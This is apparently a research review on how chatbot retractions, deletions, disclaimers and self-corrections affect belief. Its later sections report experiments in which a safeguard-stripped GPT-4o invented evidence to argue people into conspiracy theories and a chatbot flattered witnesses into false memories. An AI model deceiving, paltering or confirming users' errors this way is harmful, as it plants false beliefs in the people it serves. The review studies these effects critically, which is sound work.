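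Li (2025), in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, tested the chatbot in Chinese and English for the broadcaster DW. In Chinese it mostly refused to answer or repeated official positions, while in English it often wrote a long, informative answer and deleted it about two seconds after finishing. One of these was a 677-word answer on the camps in Xinjiang. At the speeds assumed above, a user would have had about 25 seconds to read it and would have read roughly the first 100 words. DeepSeek deleted its answers on Tibet (around 800 words) and on whether Taiwan is a sovereign state (662 words) the same way.

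### Why a deletion is not a correction

If a user reads that antibiotics cured her cold and then sees the answer replaced with "let's try a different topic", she learns nothing new about antibiotics. The claim may have been false, the filter may have reacted to a word, or the company may prefer to avoid the subject. DeepSeek's users had good reason to suspect that the company was avoiding the subject, and some may have trusted the deleted text more because someone wanted it gone.

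Much of what DeepSeek deleted was accurate. The answer on Taiwan, for instance, said that the island has its own government, military and democratic institutions, but most countries do not recognise it as a sovereign state. If a company deletes false claims, harmless slang and inconvenient facts in the same way, without explanation, users can't treat a deletion as a sign that the text was wrong.

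A visible deletion can also draw attention to the text. The Copilot case became a news story after a Reddit user noticed it, and Li advised people using DeepSeek in English to save their answers quickly.

The guardrail experiments don't measure how much deleting an answer changes what people believe, because they score classifiers on collections of answers and don't test people who saw an answer disappear. The closest evidence is the warehouse fire study, where explicitly denying a claim barely reduced its influence when nothing replaced it. A deletion doesn't deny anything, so there is little reason to expect it to work better on someone who has already read the answer.

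Deletion is still the right response to some outputs. Users could still copy working instructions for a poison if the company only put a warning above them, and anyone who hasn't reached a false passage is better off never seeing it. The company can delete the text and also say why, and some systems already produce part of the reason. The backtracking model from Sel and colleagues names the type of violation before it deletes anything, and SentGuard's verdicts include a harm category. An app could show either to the user. HaloGuard 2.0 outputs only a probability, so a company using it would need another step to find out what was wrong. A category would only explain the deletion, so someone who learns that the chatbot removed an answer for "health" reasons still wouldn't know whether to take the tablets.

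## What a retraction should say and who should deliver it

The woman with the leftover antibiotics needs a message that tells her which claim was wrong and what to do about the tablets. Psychologists have tested most parts of such a message, though usually on news stories or popular myths rather than chatbots. *The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, 2020) condenses the research into a template: state the fact, warn that a myth is coming and mention it once, explain how it misleads, and end on the fact. *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2022) gives much the same advice. Many of the same people worked on both, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

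### Naming the claim and saying that it is false

A chatbot can make dozens of claims in one conversation, so "my earlier answer was wrong" may leave the user guessing which one it means. Repeating the claim would solve this, and Lewandowsky and colleagues recommend doing so once, directly before the correction. Psychologists used to warn against repetition because familiar statements tend to seem truer, but Lewandowsky and colleagues report that researchers have tried thoroughly to make corrections backfire through familiarity alone and failed. According to Ecker and colleagues, memory research supports repeating the claim because people revise a belief more readily when they have the old claim and the correction in mind together and notice the conflict.

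People can also change their minds without reading the claim again. In *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) gave some participants only the true statement, for example that alcohol harms sleep, and not the myth that it promotes sleep. Those participants later believed the myth about as little as people who had read it again. Naming the claim in a chat is therefore useful mainly because the user has to know which one to drop.

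Sometimes a company can't tell whether a user read a false answer before the software removed it. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* found that a correction did not make people rely more on a claim they hadn't seen before. After a week, the correction no longer reduced their reliance on the claim. Sending a correction to everyone who might have seen the answer therefore carries little risk, but the company may need to repeat it.

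The message should also say outright that the claim is false. Lewandowsky and colleagues want the correction to be as prominent as the error and impossible to miss, even for someone skimming. If a chatbot opened an answer with a false claim, it should open the later reply with the retraction.

### Supplying what is true

The strongest case is for including a replacement explanation in the retraction. In the warehouse-fire experiment, withdrawing the claim without replacing it had almost no effect, while evidence of arson gave readers another explanation for the fire. Lewandowsky and colleagues add that the replacement should explain as much as the false claim did and be no more complicated.

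A true statement can fail this test. "Antibiotics act on bacteria, and viruses cause colds" explains why the claim is false but not why the woman recovered. She also needs to hear that "colds usually clear up on their own in about a week", which explains her recovery but would not, by itself, rule out that the tablets helped.

Detailed refutations, which say why a claim is false, generally work better than plain retractions. Ecker and colleagues point out that both main accounts of continued influence predict this, since the extra detail fills the gap in the story and makes the correction easier to recall. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* describes experiments in which refutations of at most 140 characters beat simple retractions of false tweets. A refutation that short could be "Antibiotics didn't cure your cold. They act on bacteria,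 and viruses cause colds." According to Lewandowsky and colleagues, the only study to test directly whether too many counterarguments backfire found that adding relevant ones generally reduced misconceptions further.

Sometimes nobody knows the right answer, or there is none, as when a chatbot has invented a court case. The retraction can still explain how someone checked the claim and why it failed.

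### Explaining how the error arose

Lewandowsky and colleagues advise explaining why people believed the claim. For a chatbot, this could mean explaining why the claim was plausible or why the model produced it. The model can often explain reliably why a claim was plausible. For example, the tablets appeared to work because the woman took them shortly before she would have recovered anyway. Explaining why the model produced the claim is riskier, because models make up reasons for their own words, as Lindsey's experiments with inserted words showed. An explanation like "I misread your question" may be invented, even though it sounds candid.

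Explaining the faulty reasoning also helps users judge other claims. Someone who learns that getting better after a treatment doesn't prove the treatment worked can apply this to cough syrup or vitamin C. The explanation probably matters most to users who have built on the claim, for example by spending ten messages planning around it. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a review of ways to counter misinformation, suggests that people who work out the causes and consequences of a false claim for themselves, as these users have, may form more entrenched beliefs.

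### Saying what to reconsider

The last part of the message tells the user which conclusions and plans depended on the claim. None of these studies tested this part separately, so the evidence for it is indirect. The influence of a withdrawn claim shows up mostly in people's answers to related questions, and Lewandowsky and colleagues give the example of someone who accepts that a relative did not get food poisoning but still avoids the restaurant. A sentence such as "you don't need to keep antibiotics for the next cold" states the consequence so that the user doesn't have to infer it.

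There is some evidence that a detailed correction can carry over without such a prompt. Swire-Thompson and colleagues asked participants whether they would advise an insomniac friend against drinking two glasses of wine before bed. People who had read a correction did better on questions like this than people who hadn't, even weeks later.

The message should also say which parts of the answer are still correct. In the experiment with the longer delay, participants who read only corrections of myths about a topic later believed true statements about it less than people who had read nothing. Swire-Thompson and colleagues caution that the test situation may have produced this result. Still, a user who learns that a chatbot was wrong about antibiotics and colds might start to doubt its correct advice about antibiotics and pneumonia.

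### Whether the order matters

Putting the truth before and after the false claim is called a truth sandwich. The usual argument for it is that the first statement frames the rest and the last is freshest in memory. Swire-Thompson and colleagues, several of whom had helped write the handbook, tested whether the order of fact and myth matters.

| Experiment | Participants | When tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
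| 1. Climate myths | 588 | Immediately | Fact-first ahead on one of three measures |
| 2. Lectures in an online climate course | 1,002 | At the end of the course | No difference |
| 3. Myths on five topics | 99 | Immediately | No difference |
| 4. The same myths | 197 | After one or three weeks | Myth-first ahead |

The first experiment asked people to estimate what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The correction gave the figure as 97%. People who read the fact first estimated 89% on average, and people who read the myth first estimated 77%. The gap is sizeable, but this estimate was the experiment's only measure, and the fourth experiment found an advantage for putting the myth first.

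Unlike the experiments above, *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* (2025) tested a complete sandwich. Its two experiments on cancer myths, with 1,046 people in total, compared the sandwich with a correction that gave the myth first and the facts afterwards. Both formats worked very well, and the sandwich had no advantage either immediately or after two weeks. An earlier test, *Debunking nutrition myths* (2023), also found that truth sandwiches reduce agreement with health myths. A chatbot's designers can choose whichever order reads naturally and focus on the content.

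### One message written three ways

The table shows three messages that the chatbot could send after telling the woman that antibiotics had cured her cold.

| Version | Message | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Bare apology | "I'm sorry for the confusion in my earlier answer." | She doesn't know which claim was wrong, or whether any was. |
| General warning | "AI can make mistakes. Please check important medical information." | She has a reason to be careful but no reason to doubt this claim more than any other. |
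| Full correction | "I said that the antibiotics cured your cold. That was wrong. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics only act on bacteria. Colds usually clear up on their own in about a week, so it looked as though the tablets had worked. You don't need to keep any for your next cold. Antibiotics do treat some bacterial infections, so do finish a course that your doctor prescribes unless they tell you to stop." | She has no outside source to check it against, and its effect may fade. |

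The full correction is still less than 90 words long. A link to a health service would supply the missing source. It is harder to keep the correction's effect from fading. In Swire-Thompson and colleagues' fourth experiment, belief in the corrected myths was higher after three weeks than after one, though still well below that of people who had read no correction. If the woman asks about a sore throat the following month, the chatbot could restate the correction, provided it can access the earlier conversation.

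### Standing disclaimers and flags on a specific claim

Many chatbots show a line such as "AI can make mistakes" beside every answer. Because it appears with right and wrong answers alike, it says nothing about which ones to doubt:

P(wrong | disclaimer) = P(wrong)

If software flags only suspicious claims, the flag can change the odds that an answer is wrong. Suppose, hypothetically, that one answer in ten is wrong, and that the flag appears on 60% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 60 wrong ones and 45 right ones would be flagged, so a flagged answer would be wrong 57% of the time. Of the 895 unflagged answers, 40 would be wrong, or about 4.5%.

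Those 40 create a separate hazard. Swire-Thompson and colleagues mention the implied truth effect, in which labelling some claims as false increases belief in unlabelled false claims. In the invented case, users would have reason to trust unflagged answers a little more than before, but not to treat them as verified.

Recent experiments give little reason to rely on standing disclaimers. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people reading about AI, finance or medicine rated how much disclaimers had influenced them, and the averages were nearly identical (3.24, 3.27 and 3.23). For the AI material, the average was 3.11 with a banner at the top and 3.12 with no disclaimer. The measure is crude, since it is hard to know what people who saw no disclaimer were rating, but the result fits banner blindness, the habit of ignoring text in a familiar position. Some participants took the disclaimer as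 a sign of honesty, and one became more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limits.

A fuller explanation of the risks had a clearer effect. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a pre-registered experiment with 500 people, it lowered trust in language models, especially when the risks concerned health, but it didn't make participants more confident about deciding when to rely on a model. Those who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust without becoming more confident. The confidence ratings measure how people felt about their decisions, and someone could feel unsure and still decide well.

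Evidence for specific flags is more favourable, but most of it comes from settings other than chatbots. Ecker and colleagues report that corrections on social media work better when they address an individual post than when they are general warnings. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reviews studies that highlighted uncertain parts of an answer or put the uncertainty into words. Some of these methods helped people rely on the model appropriately and others didn't. A general disclaimer may still be worth keeping, since it can make people more receptive to a later correction. But a company that knows a particular answer was false has no good reason to rely on a disclaimer alone.

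### Which messenger people believe

How well a correction works also depends on who delivers it, though Ecker and colleagues note that the corrector's credibility seems to matter less than that of the original falsehood's source. Trustworthiness may matter more than expertise, except perhaps on scientific subjects such as health. A chatbot that has just been wrong about antibiotics is unlikely to seem trustworthy or expert. But early evidence suggests that people respond better to corrections from someone they have a social connection with than from a stranger, which might help a chatbot correct users who have talked to it for months.

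*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) provides the most direct test. It describes earlier work by Bluvstein and colleagues (2024), in which agents that corrected their own errors seemed more humanlike and more capable than agents that made none. It also cites research on robots in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises were all tried after repeated errors, and none fully restored trust. In another line of work, AI systems that showed real improvement ended up more trusted than they were at the start. According to Sen and Lee, no earlier study had measured how a correction affects both the false belief and trust in the system that corrects it.

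Researchers recruited 120 people online and assigned 40 to each of three groups. Everyone chatted with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and their favourite dish and mentioned its own taste for Italian food. The conversation then turned to health, and Drew made a false statement. The false claims were that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron and that people who have trouble falling asleep should stay in bed. Participants rated their belief on a 7-point scale, returned to small talk, and then received a correction from Drew, an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or a webpage, depending on their group. The corrections followed the truth-sandwich format and used a style of argument in which the chatbot asks for the user's reasoning, challenges it with evidence and invites reflection.

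| Who delivered the correction | Fall in belief | Trust in Drew | Drew's perceived expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Expert chatbot | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Webpage | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

Belief change did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.64). Participants who saw Drew correct itself trusted it significantly more than either other group did, by about 0.6 standard deviations, and also perceived it as having significantly more expertise. One participant said that Drew's willingness to check and correct its own statements made it seem more honest. A participant in the expert group thought Drew had been "super friendly" to cover up a wish to lie.

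### What Sen and Lee's figures can support

Sen and Lee conclude that all three corrections worked equally well and that only self-correction left Drew's credibility undamaged. The experiment doesn't fully support either conclusion. Every group received a correction, so we don't know how far belief would have fallen if people had rated the same claim twice without one. The drop of nearly three points is probably too large for repeated rating to explain most of it, but the exact benefit of the corrections is unknown.

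The analysis also included fewer people than were recruited. The published tests have 2 and 99 degrees of freedom, which implies 102 people, and the correlations and their p-values fit groups of 33, 33 and 36. With groups that small, a non-significant difference is weak evidence of equality. The published averages and spreads give a 95% interval of roughly –0.7 to 1.1 points for the expert chatbot's advantage over Drew, so the expert could be more than a point better or somewhat worse.

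Participants seem to have rated their trust in Drew only once, in the questionnaire after the correction, so the claim "without damaging credibility" rests on a comparison between groups. Trust may have fallen in all three groups, and least in the one where Drew corrected itself. Some participants in that group said they trusted Drew less than before. The expert group rated Dr. Kerry above Drew on both trust and expertise, so part of the effect may be that people credit whoever gives the convincing explanation.

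Sen and Lee's other main result concerns the social bond. In the self-correction group, four ratings of the conversation and the relationship explained 82.5% of the variation in belief change, an extraordinary amount for a psychology experiment. The likely reason is technical. For a regression with four predictors,

F = (R² ÷ 4) ÷ ((1 − R²) ÷ d)

where R² is the share of variation explained and d is the number of residual degrees of freedom. With 33 people, d is 28 if the model contains an intercept (a constant term) and 29 if it doesn't. An R² of 0.825 then gives an F of 33.0 or 34.2, and the published value is 34.22.

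Without an intercept, R² measures how much better the model does than a guess of no change. Belief fell by 2.79 points on average, so predicting that fall for everyone would already give an R² of about 0.75. Measured in the usual way, against the average, the model's R² would be about 0.30. This reconstruction is an inference from Sen and Lee's published numbers, and they do not describe their regression this way.

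The simple correlation between belief change and how much people had disclosed about themselves to Drew is the safer figure. When the chatbot corrected itself, it was 0.382, which corresponds to about 15% of the variation. It was close to zero in the webpage group and slightly negative in the expert group, and a combined model found that the correlation depended on who gave the correction (p = 0.028). In pairwise tests, the chatbot group's correlation was significantly stronger than the expert group's (p = 0.045) but not the webpage group's (p ≈ 0.09). Participants also appear to have rated their relationship with Drew after the correction, so a persuasive correction could have improved the ratings. A larger study could reasonably test whether the correlation appears only when the chatbot corrects itself.

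The researchers also made sure that people saw the webpage, an advantage it would lack in practice. Sen and Lee note that webpage retractions often fail to reach the people who met the original error. In the four-link chain, the experiment set the chance of reaching the user close to 1 for all three messengers. A chatbot that corrects itself in the same conversation at least puts the message where the user was reading, which may matter more than any difference in persuasiveness.

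### Bots and people correcting vaccine claims

An outside corrector could also be a person or a labelled bot. In *Parental Perceptions of Dynamic Exchanges of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Misinformation and Corrections*, Tang, Burston and colleagues (2025) showed a simulated Reddit discussion to 1,576 American parents whose children were not fully vaccinated against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. One user claimed that the vaccine increases the risk of autoimmune disease, and either another user or a bot named "AI_checker" replied with the same correction.

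Parents who saw the bot's correction scored 3.53 out of 5 for accuracy on this claim, compared with 3.26 for a control group that had seen neither the claim nor the correction (p = 0.04). Parents who saw the user's correction scored 3.34, which did not differ significantly from the control group. The two corrected groups also did not differ significantly from each other, so these results do not show that bots correct better than people. Attitudes toward the vaccine hardly changed in any group.

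In other versions, someone answered the correction with a new objection, that children who aren't having sex don't need the vaccine. After this second false claim, no further correction produced a significant gain, whether it came from a user, a bot that repeated its first message or a bot that addressed the new claim. Tang and colleagues describe beliefs as resistant to change at that point. But parents who saw a second correction scored between 3.42 and 3.50 on the first claim, still above the control group and close to the 3.53 after a single bot correction. The benefit may have shrunk only enough to miss the threshold for significance.

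Only 46% to 60% of the parents correctly recalled whether a bot or a user had made the first correction, which limits what any experiment of this kind can show about how much the messenger matters. The experiment also differs from Drew's case because the bot was correcting a stranger's post, not its own mistake.

### Whether a chatbot should keep the user's trust

Sen and Lee treat preserved trust as a success and advise designers to build rapport, partly to prepare for future repair and persuasion. This advice suits a company that wants people to keep using its chatbot, but users benefit from keeping their trust only if it matches how reliable the chatbot is.

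A self-correction is some evidence of reliability, since a system that catches some of its errors leaves fewer uncorrected, but the gain can be small. If one answer in ten were wrong and a chatbot retracted answers at the rates of Llama3.1-8B in Yang and Jia's test, the share of wrong answers among those it didn't retract would fall only from 10% to 7.8%. That hardly justifies the confidence of the participant who said that knowing Drew could correct misinformation made them trust its statements more.

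Another participant thought the correction showed that Drew "learns and updates his sources". Drew had done neither, because the researchers had planned both the error and the correction. The experiment also had no group in which Drew retracted a true statement. A chatbot that backs down whenever a user objects might look just as honest, and if people trust a chatbot more for admitting an error whether or not it made one, it could gain trust by abandoning correct answers.

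It is not obviously better for people to stop believing a chatbot altogether, because they would then also ignore its correct answers, including the correction itself. The experiment on risk warnings shows that lowering trust does not by itself help people feel able to decide when to rely on a model. The woman with the antibiotics needs a reason to check the chatbot's medical claims that doesn't also make her doubt its spelling advice.

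The chatbot could deliver the correction and say who found the error, such as a pharmacist or a second model. This would keep the message in the conversation without implying that the chatbot had caught the mistake alone. Sen and Lee did not test such a message. They also measured trust with ratings, which cannot show whether that trust is deserved. A more informative experiment would have Drew make further claims after the correction, some true and some false, and count how many of each the participants accept.

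## How far a correction undoes a belief that a chatbot created

Sen and Lee's chatbot, Drew, misled people with a single statement about spinach or sleep. A chatbot can also argue for a falsehood over many messages and answer each doubt the person raises, so a correction has more to undo.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, measured both how much a chatbot increased people's belief in conspiracies and how much a correction reversed that increase. The first version of their paper, from January 2026, reports three experiments with 2,724 Americans. A later, retitled version reports four experiments with 3,996 participants.

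### Arguing people into a conspiracy theory

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers analysed only participants whose initial rating was between 25 and 75. They randomly assigned each participant to a conversation of up to ten messages with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which argued for or against the theory.

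In Study 1, extra training had removed nearly all of the model's safeguards, and its instructions allowed it to lie and invent evidence. Study 2 used the standard version with much the same instructions, and it argued for the theories just as readily.

One participant was unsure about chemtrails, the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The model endorsed the theory in its first message and cited supposed classified documents and laboratory tests that had found barium, aluminium and strontium in the air. By the end, the participant was calling on everyone to demand that the spraying stop. Their belief rating rose from 49 to 99 during the conversation, then fell to 10 after the debrief.

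Everyone who had heard the case for a theory went through this debrief. An on-screen message told them that the AI may have given them false or misleading information and that the study was about AI persuasion, and they answered questions to show they had understood. They then began a second chat, in which the model had the whole first conversation in its context window and was instructed to identify each false claim and correct it in as much detail as possible. Afterwards they rated the theory a third time.

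| Average change in belief, in points | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After hearing the case for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| From there to the end of the debrief | –19.2 | –15.4 |
| Start to finish, misled and then debriefed | –5.8 | –3.2 |
| Start to finish, heard only the case against | –12.1 | –12.9 |

The first two rows don't add up exactly to the third, probably because each figure comes from a separate comparison. The January version gave smaller falls of 17.7 and 14.6 points after the debrief, but the same final positions.

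### Whether any influence was left

Costello and colleagues conclude that the debrief more than undid the effect of the misleading conversation, and participants did end up believing the theories less than they had at the start. But the debrief both retracted what the first model had said and gave people reasons to doubt the theories. Such reasons lower belief even in someone who hasn't been misled, so comparing participants' final belief with their starting belief is too easy a test of whether the debrief undid the effect.

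The last row of the table allows a harder comparison. People who heard only the case against a theory ended 12.1 points below their start in Study 1 and 12.9 in Study 2. Those who were misled first ended about 6 and 10 points higher than that, respectively. Costello and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it follows from their figures. The gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, since the margins of error in the January version give ranges of roughly 4 to 9 points and 7 to 13 points.

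If the debrief had been as strong an argument as the conversation against the theory, the gaps would mean that about 46% of the induced belief survived in Study 1 and about 82% in Study 2, so the belief would be far from "more than undone". However, nobody knows whether they were equally strong, and there are reasons to think they weren't.

The debrief may have been less persuasive than the conversation in which a model argued against a theory. Its instructions focused on the first model's false claims, whereas the model arguing against a theory could directly address whatever made the participant half believe it. Participants could also leave the debrief after one message, compared with two in the main conversation, and by then they had been answering questions for some time. A weaker debrief would produce a gap between the groups even if the misleading conversation had no lasting effect.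 But participants in the debrief were also told that the AI had misled them, which the other group never was. This could have made the debrief more persuasive, in which case the gap would understate the lasting effect. The figures are compatible with a lasting effect of several points but don't prove one.

In their meta-analysis, Chan and Albarracin separately measure how far corrections move belief, which they count as positive, and how much of the misinformation's influence survives, which they count as negative. They then combine the two, so a total of zero means that correction and persistence are equally large. Costello and colleagues measured the first quantity well, but measuring the second requires a group that gets the same rebuttals without having been misled.

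### True statements that mislead

The debrief may not have undone all of the conversation's effect, because most of what the model said in favour of the theories was accurate. The researchers had another AI system, connected to a search engine, rate the accuracy of 95,705 claims, about 40 per conversation. In the misleading conversations of Study 1, it scored 19.7% of claims below 40 out of 100. That is roughly eight clearly doubtful claims per conversation, with around 32 that were at least partly right.

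Paltering is using true statements to create a false impression. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 13.4 points in Study 1 and 9.7 points in Study 2. A debrief that goes through the false claims one by one does little to address the true ones. The chemtrails participant might learn that the classified documents never existed and still remember, correctly, that governments have seeded clouds to make rain. A retraction of this kind of argument has to explain which parts were false and why the true parts don't support the conclusion.

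Study 3 tested prevention. The researchers used the standard model again but told it to persuade only with accurate and truthful arguments. Belief in the theories rose by 4.8 points, well under half the rise in Study 2, while the conversations against the theories worked about as well as before. In about 15% of cases, the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed. Some of these conversations began in favour of the theory and turned against it as the model brought in accurate facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. The added instruction did not stop paltering, which is the use of true statements to mislead.

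### What people learned from the debrief

Participants learned in quick succession that the AI had misled them, that the researchers were studying persuasion, and that particular claims were false. Any of these could have lowered the third rating. Someone who has just read about the purpose of the study may choose a low number because it seems to be the right answer. The researchers took no rating between the on-screen message and the second chat, so it is unclear how much the rebuttals added.

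The announcement also gives people more reason for doubt than an ordinary retraction would. Someone who learns that a model was instructed to deceive them has grounds to distrust the whole conversation, whereas a user whose chatbot says "I was wrong about the antibiotics" may reasonably keep trusting the rest of what it said. So a routine correction would probably achieve less than the debrief did, even with equally good facts.

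The participants were also unusually easy to reach. They had signed up for a study whose consent form warned them about inaccurate information, and the debrief was part of the session. In the four-link chain described earlier, the chance that the message reached the user was therefore close to 1. If a chatbot convinces someone about chemtrails at home, that person may close the window with their belief at 99 and never reopen the conversation.

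The participants were also unsure to begin with, because the researchers had left out committed believers and committed sceptics. This made the comparison fair, but the results describe a belief that was only a few minutes old. Nobody had yet lost anything because of it, argued about it with family, or thrown away a prescription.

For the third rating, participants were asked directly how true the theory was. The warehouse-fire experiments showed that the continued influence effect appears mostly in answers to questions that don't mention the withdrawn claim. A participant who rates chemtrails at 10 could still explain a hazy sky or a neighbour's cough differently from someone who never heard the argument. Costello and colleagues asked no such questions, so their result shows that people stopped endorsing the claim but leaves open whether they still used it to explain other things.

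### Beliefs that the debrief did not mention

The misleading conversations also affected beliefs they hadn't covered. Participants filled in a 15-item questionnaire about other common conspiracy theories before and after the first chat. Belief in these rose among people who had heard the case for their own theory and fell among those who had heard the case against it.

Trust in AI also rose in Study 1, by 0.51 points on a 7-point scale after the misleading conversations and by 0.37 after the accurate ones. Participants found the misleading model's arguments stronger, its information newer and its manner more collaborative. The researchers suggest that it seemed more collaborative because it agreed with what participants already half believed, while the accurate model had to challenge them.

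Costello and colleagues do not report repeating either measure after the debrief, so it is unknown whether the correction reversed these changes. It may have, since hearing the case against one theory lowered belief in others, and discovering the deception presumably damaged trust in AI. But the second model had instructions to rebut what the first had said. If a conversation about the Kennedy assassination had made someone more suspicious of vaccines, those instructions would not have led the second model to discuss vaccines.

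### What could happen after the session

Participants gave their last rating right after the debrief, and Costello and colleagues describe no later follow-up. An average rating below the starting point is reassuring only if the correction lasts about as long as the persuasion.

One way to see this is to treat the rise and the fall in Study 1 as two separate effects that fade at their own rates:

later belief – starting belief = (m × 13.6) – (c × 19.2)

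where m is the share of the misleading effect that survives and c is the share of the correction that survives. Suppose that after two months 80% of the first and 50% of the second remain, both invented figures. The result is 10.9 – 9.6, so the average person would be 1.3 points above their starting level, having left the session almost 6 points below it. In general, belief ends up above the start whenever c is less than about 71% of m.

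The formula is a simplification, but it fits the retrieval account of continued influence. Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that the effect of a correction can fade within weeks. Other studies have followed people for weeks or months, but none tracked a belief that a chatbot had created and then corrected.

### False memories when nobody corrects them

A chatbot can also change what people think they saw. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery. Most of them then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained something false. One asked whether there was a camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.

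One group answered a written survey, and another answered a chatbot with a fixed script. A third group talked to a chatbot running on a language model, instructed to agree with and reinforce their answers. If a participant accepted the detail about the car, this chatbot confirmed it, added that the camera had probably recorded the vehicle, and praised the participant's attention. A control group skipped the interview. Everyone then took a memory test and repeated it a week later.

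| How people met the false details | False memories at once, out of five | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (control) | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Written survey | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Chatbot that confirmed their answers | 1.82 | 1.84 |

Nobody retracted the false details during that week, and people who had talked to the confirming chatbot still believed as many of them at the end. They also remained more confident in their false memories than the control group was.

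The gap in false memories between the chatbot group and the control group, which had no interview, shrank from 1.28 to 0.82 because the control group's errors nearly doubled. The memory test itself may have suggested false details to them, or they may have forgotten the video and started guessing. The figures are therefore stronger evidence that the false memories persisted than that the chatbot's effect stayed the same size.

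The test also cannot fully separate memory from deference. Participants believed they were talking to an AI police chatbot, so some may have reported a car because the police seemed sure of it, without remembering one themselves.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion outside the police setting. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary of it, others discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and the rest did neither. The misleading summary raised the number of false memories, and the misleading chatbot raised it significantly more.

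These studies did not test a retraction, so they provide a baseline but little evidence of how well one would work. A false memory may be harder to correct than belief in a conspiracy theory, because a person who seems to remember seeing a car may read "the robbers came on foot" and conclude that the correction is wrong.

### The *Science* paper and its expression of concern

The best-known evidence that a correction can last is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, 2024). GPT-4 Turbo talked to 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory and gave them evidence that addressed their own reasons for believing it. Belief fell by about 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. The participants held these beliefs before the study, so the result applies to chatbot-made beliefs only by analogy. The analogy is fairly encouraging,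 because a belief held for years ought to be harder to shift than one formed ten minutes ago.

In 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article. Journals use these notices to warn readers about a possible problem while they look into it, without retracting the article. According to Phelan's summary in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand learned that other people were having trouble reproducing some of the published values, investigated, and found two faults. The analysis code didn't apply the rules for screening out participants as the article described them. The public dataset also contained extra rows added by an error in merging code.

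The three researchers sent *Science* a corrected analysis that starts from the raw data. They report that its results match the original ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The journal was still evaluating the corrected analysis when it published the notice.

Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist, said he and his students had reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. Costello said that none of the findings would change, although he declined to give details during the review.

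Screening rules determine which participants are included, so inconsistencies in them could have created or inflated an effect. The independent experiments make that unlikely for the immediate fall in belief. The two-month result is less secure, because Nyhan does not mention a delayed follow-up in his remarks and the evidence for that result comes from the dataset under review. The finding is reasonable to rely on provisionally, with somewhat more confidence in the 20% fall than in its persistence for two months.

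Research on ordinary fact-checks suggests that their effects vary a lot in how long they last. Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, cite fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom whose effects were still detectable after two weeks, and corrections of COVID-19 misperceptions in the United States, Great Britain and Canada whose effects disappeared within weeks.

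### Conspiracy theories about events in the news

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tried the same approach when few facts were available. They ran one experiment 3 to 11 days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and another 6 to 8 days after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The first had 472 participants and the second had 1,042, all of whom held conspiratorial views about the event.

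A conversation with the model lowered belief in the participant's own theory by about 7 points out of 100, compared with a chat about something unrelated. It also lowered belief more than a list of the known facts did, by 5.6 points in the first experiment and 6.5 in the second. In the Trump case, where almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the model's arguments relied less on evidence and more on the need for caution while information was scarce. This suggests that telling people "nobody knows yet" can do some good in a retraction when there is no true explanation to offer.

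The researchers then waited for another shocking event and asked the same people about it. Two months after the first attempt on Trump, police found another gunman on his property. People who had had the debunking conversation had roughly half the odds of saying that the truth about this incident would stay hidden from most people. The follow-up to the Kirk experiment concerned a shooting and arson attack at a church in Michigan. The main planned analysis of 872 returning participants found no effect on conspiracy beliefs about the attack (a difference of 0.5 points, p = 0.75), but belief in conspiracy theories in general was 3.3 points lower (p = 0.044).

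Costello and colleagues also planned to analyze whether people whose belief fell more in the first session believed less in the follow-up. They treat this analysis as only suggestive, because the people who change their minds most may differ in other ways. "Suggestive" is about right for the follow-ups as a whole, which produced one clear result, one null and one that only just passes the usual threshold. Both follow-ups test whether the correction carried over to a new claim, which is harder. Neither included a question about the original theory, so they don't show whether the correction itself lasted.

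### Getting better at spotting the next falsehood

A correction can completely undo one false belief and still leave the person just as likely to accept the next one. Jaidka and colleagues distinguish object-level learning, in which a person corrects a particular belief, from metalearning, in which the person learns the checking procedure well enough to use it without help.

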